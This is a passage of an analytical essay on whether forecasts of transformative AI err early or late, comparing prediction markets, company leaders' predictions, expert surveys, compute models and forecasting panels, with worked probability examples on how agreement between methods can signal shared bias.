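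The declining value of money pushes prices down. If a dollar will be worth only m times as much after transformative AI as it would be without it, then, leaving interest aside, the price should be

price = qm ÷ (qm + 1 − q)

If the true chance is 20%, a contract's price is 11 cents when money loses half its value to the winner and 2 cents when it loses nine-tenths. This bias toward late forecasts affects contracts on transformative AI itself. It hardly affects contracts on a test score or a company's announcement, because money will be worth about the same whether or not those happen.

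Thin trading lets all these errors persist. If only $10,000 is at stake and the price is wrong by five cents, correcting it earns at most a few hundred dollars, which doesn't pay for much research. A wide gap between offers to buy and to sell also makes the implied probability unclear. If buyers offer 6 cents and sellers ask for 10, the implied chance could be anywhere from about one in 17 to one in ten, a large difference when forecasting the date of an unlikely event.

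The contract's wording can cause further errors. If a contract pays when a company announces that it has built AGI, the company might announce early for publicity, or build AGI but avoid the term for legal reasons. Suppose the true chance is 5%, and a $1 contract fails to pay in a fifth of the cases where it should and pays by mistake in 3% of the others. The missed payouts lower the fair price by 1 cent, and the mistaken payouts raise it by almost 3. When the event is unlikely, even a small risk of a mistaken payout makes the date look too early.

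### Whether prices lean early or late

Interest rates have almost no short-run track record in forecasting transformative AI. The statistical link that Chow and colleagues found implies that US economic growth will average 2.6% a year for the ten years after 2022, which can't be checked until the end of 2032. For now, any judgment about which way the method errs has to be based on how it works.

For interest rates, a late bias is easier to defend than an early one. If an economic explosion were ten years away, rates could stay low because traders can't wait long enough for the bet to pay off, because their winnings would be worthless by then, or because the people who own safe bonds expect to lose from AI. If it were a century away, public debt and data center borrowing could push rates somewhat too high, but the error would be limited. Even if AI caused the entire rise in rates since 2022,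 the implied chance of an explosion within ten years would be only about 12%. The case for a late bias is still weak, because economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise safe rates.

Prediction markets do not consistently err in one direction. A low-priced contract on a narrow AI milestone within a few years probably makes the milestone look too near. For transformative AI itself, having money locked up until the contract resolves pushes the price one way, and the falling value of the winnings pushes it the other. Which effect is larger depends on how much traders expect a dollar to be worth after transformative AI arrives.

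## Forecasts by the heads of AI companies

Unlike a bond trader, who loses money by being wrong about transformative AI, the head of an AI company can gain from a forecast whether or not it comes true, because investors and recruits act on it long before the predicted date. But company heads also see models that nobody outside their companies has used, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones.

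The usual argument that AI company heads forecast too early starts with fundraising. Their companies need huge amounts of capital before their products earn it back, and investors will pay more for a company whose software is about to do most human work. Early forecasts also help with recruiting and publicity, because researchers want to work where they expect the breakthrough to happen, and journalists write more about a date two years away than one thirty years away. Even sincere leaders would tend to give earlier dates than equally well-informed outsiders, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found AI companies.

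Inside knowledge should make forecasts more accurate, but mainly over short periods. Someone who has seen the next model's test results knows a lot about the next six months but hardly more than anyone else about 2035. A company leader's commercial interest doesn't weaken in the same way over longer periods, so a good short-run record supports their long-range dates less than it would support a disinterested forecaster's.

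### Predictions with dates

Two collections list many of these forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* is a yearly review, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions". The table also includes two statements that companies made in their own names.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
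| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" in 2025 or "next year for sure" | 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
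| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), 2025 | AI that can invent theories like relativity is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant discoveries" from 2028 | 2026 | Too cautious |

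Musk's forecasts are the clearest misses. The event he first predicted is eleven months overdue, and his second forecast postponed much the same event by a year. AI is now better than nearly everyone at some things, such as mathematics, but it fell short in Epoch AI's trial on real work.

Whether Altman was right is more debatable. Programmers were already handing work to AI agents in 2025, so the answer depends on what counts as joining the workforce.

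OpenAI's forecast erred in the other direction. One of its models disproved an Erdős conjecture in May 2026, which was more than a very small discovery. Altman also said in 2025 that models would "maintain the same rate of progress" in the second half of the decade as in the first, which looks too slow if the recent acceleration is real.

### Ninety percent of the code

How accurate Amodei's coding forecast looks depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the forecast a little over seven months after he made it. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, so the post generously assumed Anthropic's own. AI was writing around 90% of the code that a minority of Anthropic's teams added to its shared software, but the company's average was more like 50%. Counting all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, would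 have put the figure closer to 90%.

By then Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held for many teams and "not uniformly". Leaders who judge their own forecasts this generously make their record look better than it is.

Other people's paraphrases make these forecasts look worse. Amodei said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, but people often repeat this without the "may". A year later, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast, starting from the expectation that it would look ridiculous, and concluded that Amodei had been wrong mainly in putting it too simply.

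Redwood Research estimated that the 90% mark would take 9 to 15 months. That is two to three times as long as the middle of Amodei's range, but only three to nine months after his deadline. It also guessed that the engineers would be less than twice as productive even at 90%, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader who took Amodei's forecast to mean that programmers were nearly obsolete would have been much further off than Amodei.

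Todd reached a similar figure for company leaders in general, finding that they were only a little too optimistic and that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The Ledger's score is harsher, with only one of five settled forecasts coming true, but it is consistent with Todd's finding because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. The length of the delay is more useful than the number of missed deadlines for judging which way a method errs.

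### Reasons to sound slower

Commercial interest doesn't always favor early dates, since a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to describe its progress as ordinary. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei instead called on the industry to slow down. Fear of regulation evidently didn't decide what he said. His warning could also be read as an advertisement for his own product, but by that standard almost any statement would count as evidence of hype.

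Securities law puts a different kind of pressure on company forecasts. Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a document describing its business and risks, and American investors can sue over a serious falsehood or omission in it. That discourages a company both from boasting and from hiding progress it expects. In its early November filing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models. The amended statement commits the company to much more than "may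 imminently meet", which alone would mean little because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk.

Secrecy at AI companies makes outsiders forecast too late a date for transformative AI. A company that finds a way to speed up its research keeps it secret so that competitors can't copy it, and outsiders go on extrapolating the old pace.

### METR's access to Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, a rare chance to compare a company's statements with its private information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the results. In METR's main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

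That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was rather slow, which could make the later acceleration look larger. METR's overall judgment that the pace had roughly doubled also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

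Anthropic had been more reserved in public. Its August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

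Anthropic's safety threshold was also set at two, so the company had a reason to prefer "not yet". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

An earlier report, Anthropic's risk report from February, leaned the same way. METR (2026) found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence.

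Anthropic's chief executive overstated AI's role in an interview, while the company understated it in its risk reports. These are only a few statements from one company, but they suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the audience. A forecaster who relied only on Anthropic's risk reports would probably have predicted dates that were too late.

Some overstatement may be honest, because leaders who hear every day how much AI speeds up their staff's work could easily expect too much too soon. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even if that figure were accurate, models were improving only about twice as fast, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

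But treating everything company heads say as marketing also misled people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that company insiders had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a large acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's central estimate is right, the insiders' warnings were a better guide than the outsiders' skepticism, although most of the warnings were too vague to score.

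### Google DeepMind in October and November

Google DeepMind gave two rather different accounts within two months. In one, from October 2026, it reported no significant speedup in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an above-trend score for one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment.

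On November 29, The News International reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. AI could help a lab release models more often without increasing its total progress each year, and the lab's judgment may have changed as newer models arrived. But rivals were by then reporting that AI was speeding up their research, so a lab that reported no speedup risked seeming to have fallen behind. The October account deserves more weight as a description of the lab at that time because it included figures, while the November one was a remark in an interview. A forecaster who relied only on the November interview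 would expect faster progress than one who relied only on the October figures.

### Memorable predictions and fair samples

All three forecasts by company heads that the Ledger has settled were misses. Suppose each had a 60% chance of coming true. The chance that all three would fail is then

0.4³ = 0.064

or about 6%, which looks like decent evidence of an early bias. But the calculation works only if nobody chose the forecasts for being striking. If leaders made thirty such forecasts, about twelve would fail even if their probabilities were exactly right, and anyone could pick three memorable ones from the twelve. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges a related problem in its own sample: people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

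Cautious forecasts are easier to forget. The Ledger's list of eleven forecasts, for example, leaves out one by IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. In March 2025 he rejected Amodei's figure and said AI could write "more like 20-30%" of code, as Fortune (2025) reported. He gave no date and was speaking about the industry as a whole, but AI passed that share at leading AI companies soon afterward.

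Selecting impressive successes would distort the score in the opposite direction, making technology executives look like the best forecasters available. For example, Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A fair sample would include every checkable forecast made by a fixed list of leaders over a fixed period, including the unremarkable ones. The graders should write down what counts as success before knowing the results, record how strongly each leader hedged, and measure how early or late each event was, including events that arrived before their forecast dates. A commenter on the yearly review suggested using software to gather and grade the casual predictions of about a hundred prominent people, which would remove much of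 the temptation to pick particular forecasts. A simpler method would be to put the same questions to company heads in advance and score all the answers, as the AI Digest's survey did with its volunteers.

### From six months to several years

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic is apparently the only AI company with an official date. Anthropic predicts "powerful AI" by early 2027, which was about 22 months away in March 2025. Its definition requires, among other things, that the systems match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

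Todd's finding can correct that date in two ways. If delays are a fixed length, up to 12 months, powerful AI should arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. If they grow in proportion to the original forecast, up to three times as long, the range extends to September 2030:

22 months × 3 = 66 months

For Altman's date of January 2029, the same two corrections give latest dates of about 2030 and 2037. Both corrections fit promises about the next six months equally well, so those promises can't show which correction is right.

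The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for AI that outperforms human researchers to 2027, which makes the shorter delay more plausible, though that revision relied heavily on METR's study of Anthropic itself. For the longer forecasts, delays proportional to the forecast's length seem more likely, since inside information helps less with them. Either correction moves the dates later, so leaders' headline forecasts probably tend to be too early, even though their companies' more formal statements sometimes understate the pace. The bias is larger if these dates are read as forecasts of transformative AI, because Anthropic, Altman and Hassabis were describing AI's capabilities rather than its economic effects.

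## Whether the errors offset one another

Unlike most other forecasters, company heads have a record of predicting dates that were too early. If other methods err late, comparing their dates with those of company heads might cancel some of the error, as epidemiologists hope when they compare studies with opposite biases. The table gives the direction of each method's error twice, once judged from how the method works and once from its short-run record. The confidence ratings apply to the direction of the error, not its size.

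| Method | Date and event | Direction expected from its workings | Confidence | Direction in the short-run record | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimates | 2052: someone can afford to train a transformative model | Unclear | – | Late | High |
| Benchmark trends | 2028 to 2031: AI completes year-long software tasks 80% of the time | Early, if read as a date for transformative AI | Medium | Late | Medium |
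| Base rates | After 2100: AGI | Late | Medium | Too little to judge | – |
| Surveys of researchers | 2047: high-level machine intelligence | Unclear | – | Late | Low |
| Forecasting panels | 2047 to 2050: most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Late | Low | Late | High |
| Market prices | No date, but at most about a 12% chance of an economic explosion or extinction by 2036 | Late | Low | Too little to judge | – |
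| Company heads | 2027 to 2030: "powerful AI" or AGI | Early | Medium | Slightly early | Medium |

Based on how they work, two methods should err early and three late, and triangulation needs errors in both directions. But of the five methods with a short-run record, four erred late, and the fifth, forecasts by company heads, erred early only slightly.

The four findings that forecasts erred late overlap. Computation, time horizons, test scores and mathematical milestones all ran ahead of forecasts over much the same years, and much of the surprise came from the faster progress that began in 2024. For example, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. If progress slowed again, forecasters who had adjusted to the faster pace could all start erring early.

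### Two methods that both give 2040

An invented example shows why the direction of the errors matters. Suppose two methods both forecast transformative AI in 2040. Each has a bias of 0 to 15 years, and random error can move its date by up to 3 years either way.

If a method errs early, the true date can be as late as 2040 + 15 + 3 = 2058 or as early as 2040 − 3 = 2037. If it errs late, the true date lies between 2022 and 2043. When one method errs each way, the true date must satisfy both conditions:

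2037 to 2058 and 2022 to 2043 → 2037 to 2043

Combining the two wide ranges gives a narrow one. If both methods instead err late, each allows 2022 to 2043, so the second method doesn't narrow the range. A reader in December 2026 can rule out the years that have already passed, but that still leaves 2027 to 2043.

Methods with opposite biases seldom agree, so forecasters can rarely rely on agreement between them.

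### Agreement as a sign of shared bias

Keep the same example, but leave out random error and assume that every bias between 0 and 15 years is equally likely. Opposite biases push the two dates apart, so the gap between them is the sum of the biases. The dates fall within three years of each other only if both biases are small:

chance of agreement, opposed biases = (3² ÷ 2) ÷ 15² = 2%

With shared biases, the gap is the difference between them. Two methods that are both 12 years late agree perfectly.

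chance of agreement, shared biases = 1 − (12 ÷ 15)² = 36%

Agreement is therefore 18 times as likely when the biases are shared. Suppose someone is 70% confident that the two methods err in opposite directions, and then learns that their dates agree. That confidence should fall to

(0.7 × 0.02) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.36) ≈ 11%

The narrow range of 2037 to 2043 is justified only if there are strong reasons, apart from the two methods' agreement, to believe that their biases are opposed. The calculation also doesn't show whether a shared bias is early or late. If both methods erred early, the range in the first example would be 2037 to 2058.

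The ratio of 18 to 1 depends heavily on the assumption that a bias of 14 years is as likely as a bias of one year. Methods that are often about right will often agree, whichever way they err the rest of the time. The next table adds a chance that a method has no bias and otherwise keeps the even spread.

| Chance that a method is unbiased | Agreement if biases are opposed | Agreement if biases are shared | Ratio | 70% confidence in opposed biases becomes |
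|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 36% | 18 to 1 | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 33% | 2.9 to 1 | 45% |
| 50% | 36% | 44% | 1.2 to 1 | 65% |

If half of all methods are unbiased, agreement between methods is very little evidence about which way they err. Random error also weakens the argument. Adding back an evenly distributed error of up to three years for each method lowers the ratio in the first row from 18 to about 10.

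Nobody knows which row describes long-range AI forecasting. Even the short-run record has examples of both. The AI Digest's volunteers were almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score for 2025, while Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress was far too low.

### The mid-century agreement of 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, a compute model, two surveys and a forecasting tournament all put advanced AI near the middle of the century. Cotra's compute model had a median of 2052. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060, and its 2023 survey gave 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

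*Timelines to Transformative AI*, Convergence Analysis' comparison of forecasts from these years, found that most of the recent medians were 10 to 40 years away. It called this similarity notable, since the forecasts could have been spread over centuries, but warned against reading too much into it.

That warning looks right, because later evidence suggests that all three methods tended to give dates that were too late. Effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed, and AI reached mathematical milestones and test scores well before most of the surveyed researchers and tournament forecasters expected.

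Some forecasters have revised their forecasts accordingly. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040, and by 2026 superforecasters gave an earlier date than they had before, even though the event in question was harder to achieve. The experts' date moved slightly later, but the newer panel was a different group answering a harder question.

Even without this later evidence, a reader in 2022 could have suspected that the two methods shared a bias. Cotra's date of 2052 and that year's survey date of 2060 were only eight years apart. If each method's bias is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 15 years, the dates fall within eight years of each other 78% of the time when the biases run in the same direction and 14% when they run in opposite directions. That 5.5 to 1 ratio is enough to lower a 70% confidence in opposite biases to 30%. The reader would still not have known whether the shared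 bias was toward early or late dates.

The agreement was also weaker than the dates suggest. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was for an event well short of transformative AI. They gave something much closer to it only a 13% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model gave a 50% chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2052. If both had answered the same question, their dates would have been decades apart.

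Other forecasts from the same period didn't fit the pattern. Davidson's base rates gave a median after 2100. Convergence Analysis reports that the Metaculus median was 2041 in February 2023 and moved to 2031 within a year. It also reports that the median answer for AGI in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans was 2025. With so many forecasts available, a person can find agreement on almost any decade by choosing which ones to count.

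Forecasts from compute models also differed from one another. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" (2023) replaces Cotra's brain comparisons with a test in which a judge reads a text and must decide whether a scientist or an AI model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure. Epoch AI used the measured relationship between training computation and performance to estimate when the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains. It reasoned that the model could then do the work of writing the paper.

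Epoch AI then estimated when a developer could afford this much computation, much as Cotra had done. It arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033, 19 years before Cotra's median. Epoch AI meant its estimate of computation as an upper limit, because there may be ways to do science that take less computation than imitating scientists. But the relationship used for this estimate wrongly implies that an ideal judge could recognize existing models after a few words, so Epoch AI had little confidence in extending it to much larger models.

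### Shared assumptions and shared habits

Part of the agreement probably came from shared assumptions about computing. Cotra assumed growth rates that were too low, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the tournament superforecasters' predictions about training computation have also proved wrong. Forecasters also read one another, so some of the matching dates may repeat a single opinion, which Convergence Analysis calls an information cascade.

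A habit of placing advanced AI about thirty years away would produce agreement too, whatever the truth. More than a third of the medians that Convergence Analysis collected were 20 to 40 years ahead. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis that found a similar habit, at 15 to 25 years, though in a small set of predictions. The surveys of experts allow a rough check:

| Survey year | Event | Median date | Years ahead |
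|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27–28 |
| 2016 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | AI does 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical person | 2068 | 50 |
| 2019 | AI does 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 24 |

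The predicted wait varied from 24 to 50 years, so a habit of always predicting the same wait explains little. Different definitions explain some of the variation, but not the drop from 38 to 24 years between two surveys that asked about the same event. Researchers appear to have been responding to something, most likely the arrival of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

The survey dates in the table moved later between 2012 and 2018, partly because the later surveys asked about harder events. This is an exception to the usual account, in which forecasts of AI keep moving earlier. AI researchers in 2018 could have cited this recent trend to defend their dates.

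### Does a shared shift confirm the new dates?

In a review published through RAND in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues rely on forecasts moving in the same direction rather than on forecasts agreeing on a date. They grade each kind of evidence about AI timelines by how consistent and independent it is. The shift toward earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and compute models gets the top grade, as do trends in computation and investment. Individual dates and forecasts of economic effects get the lowest. As an experiment, the researchers had language models draft most of the review, and they directed and checked the work.

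The low grade for individual dates seems fair, but the high grade for the shift is harder to accept, at least as a judgment about independence. The same review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. More importantly, survey respondents and Metaculus users were reacting to the same events, and both moved their dates earlier when ChatGPT appeared. Their movement is good evidence that they now consider their old dates too late, but much weaker evidence that the new dates are right, because people who learn from the same surprise can all adjust too little or too much.

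When two methods' forecasts move together, we can't tell from the shift alone whether they have become more accurate. Suppose both move from 2060 to 2045 after the same news. If the true date is 2035, both are closer than before but still ten years late. If it is 2055, they have gone from five years late to ten years early.

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that each correction was too small, so a reversal is more informative than another revision in the same direction. Late in 2025 some forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates later. Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus median became two years later over the 12 months to February 2026.

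Sarma and colleagues are right that these reversals are small compared with the shift of the previous five years, but the reversals do suggest that the bias of 2020 had shrunk by then. In 2026, however, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier again, three times in a row.

### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasts now range from 2027 to 2050 or later. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that outperforms the best human research teams in 2027, and Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by the beginning of that year. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gave about 2030 for AI that could automate the whole economy. The Metaculus median for AGI was 2033 in February 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters gave 2047 and the experts gave 2050.

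These forecasts do not meet the requirement that all the methods address the same question. An AI company could replace its researchers years before any product outperforms 90% of professionals in every desk job. 80,000 Hours also points out that the Metaculus question's definition of AGI is too strict because it requires robotic skills, and too loose because it requires neither long independent work nor new scientific ideas. A forecast based on this definition could therefore give a date later or earlier than the arrival of AI that can do most remote jobs.

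The forecasts also come from different times. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November. The panelists might give earlier dates today.

The forecasts agree most closely at the early end, but that agreement is mostly not independent. Lifland and colleagues extended several measures of progress and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One method extrapolates METR's estimate of the recent pace of progress at Anthropic. Another extrapolates Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated. A third keeps only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate, which moves the median to February 2027. If progress at Anthropic was slower than METR estimated, the first and third methods would both give dates that are too early.

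Anthropic's prediction for early 2027 does little to confirm METR's study, because both rest partly on the same internal evidence. A fault in that evidence would distort both.

The forecasts at the two ends of the range come closer to what the epidemiologists want, because company heads have tended to be too early and panels too late. Short-run results support both tendencies. Murphy and colleagues note that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of the company heads' warnings. If each group keeps erring in the same direction, AI able to do nearly all desk work will arrive after the company heads' dates of 2027 to 2030 and before the panel's dates of 2047 to 2050.

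A range of about two decades is not very precise, and even that depends on the short-run directions holding over much longer periods. The panel's date is also less certain than a single median suggests. Murphy and colleagues find that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts is disagreement between people and half is each person's own uncertainty. Some panelists probably hold views close to those of the company heads.

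Nor does averaging the two ends cancel their errors, unless the errors happen to be the same size. Altman's date of January 2029 and the superforecasters' 2047 average to 2038. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032, so that Altman was three years early and the superforecasters were 15 years late:

(−3 + 15) ÷ 2 = 6 years late

Short-run errors suggest that company heads and panelists err by different amounts. Company heads were off by months on promises about the next six months, while panelists gave 2030 as the date for test scores that AI reached in 2026. A simple average of the two groups' forecasts would therefore probably give too late a date. But short-run errors are a poor guide to long-run ones, so nobody can use them to calculate the right weights.

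### Fast progress on tests, slow change in the economy

The evidence for a shared late bias comes mostly from computation and test scores, but transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society. A skeptic can accept that forecasters underestimated test scores and still think their dates for transformative AI are about right, or even too early. Sarma and colleagues describe a group of "economic skeptics" who may expect AGI soon but no economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

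Some evidence supports people who forecast later dates. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found almost no effect of AI on the labor market up to early 2024. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as people who forecast early dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people who forecast late dates predict.

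The two studies are old for this subject, and neither tested the agents of 2026. But Todd confirms that there had still been no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. Most forecasters had expected this, even though they underestimated how fast the technology would improve.

Revenue is the main exception. *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic's was about $65 billion by then. Epoch AI also treats revenue as a possible counterexample to Patel's view, because businesses don't usually pay so much for something merely impressive.

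The revenue figures also help explain why GDP has barely moved. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year in July 2026, and American GDP is roughly $30 trillion:

$100 billion ÷ $30 trillion ≈ 0.3%

Something that small is hard to see in national statistics, however fast it grows. If their revenue tripled every year, it would equal a tenth of today's GDP in about three years, and if it doubled every year, in about five. Revenue is only a crude measure of economic effect, and neither growth rate is sure to last. Still, the unremarkable GDP figures of 2026 do little to decide between a forecast of transformative AI in 2032 and one in 2060, because someone who held either forecast could have predicted them.

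The skeptics' stronger point concerns the time between a capable system and its effects:

date of transformative AI = date of capable AI + time for the economy to change

Cotra forecast the year someone could afford to train a transformative model, and AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption, so both leave out the time the economy takes to change after capable AI arrives. Read as dates for transformative AI, their forecasts are too early because of this omission and too late because they put capable AI too far in the future, and the two errors could cancel. If capable AI arrives in 2032 and the economy takes 20 years to change, transformative AI arrives in 2052, which is Cotra's median. If the economy takes five years, transformative AI arrives in 2037 and her median is 15 years late.

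The offsetting that forecasters look for between methods when they triangulate may instead be happening inside individual forecasts. This would be accidental, and it can't be checked yet. It also requires a long delay. Twenty years is at the short end of the two to four decades that electricity took to raise productivity in American manufacturing, where factories had to replace machinery and rearrange their floors. AI could spread faster, because it reaches users through computers they already own and a very capable system could help organizations adopt it. But regulation, liability and public opposition can delay software too, and robots have to be built one at a time.

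The answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* suggest that the delay between AGI and transformation could even be negative. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, which together imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Yet experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is rough, because it sets medians against an average and because the AGI question resolves only once most of the panel agrees that AGI has arrived. But a good part of the panel seems to think that AI could transform society before it can do every desk job.

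That makes a 20-year delay less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. The mid-century dates are probably still too late for transformative AI, but this is clearly less certain than it is for forecasts of AI's abilities, which don't depend on how long adoption takes.
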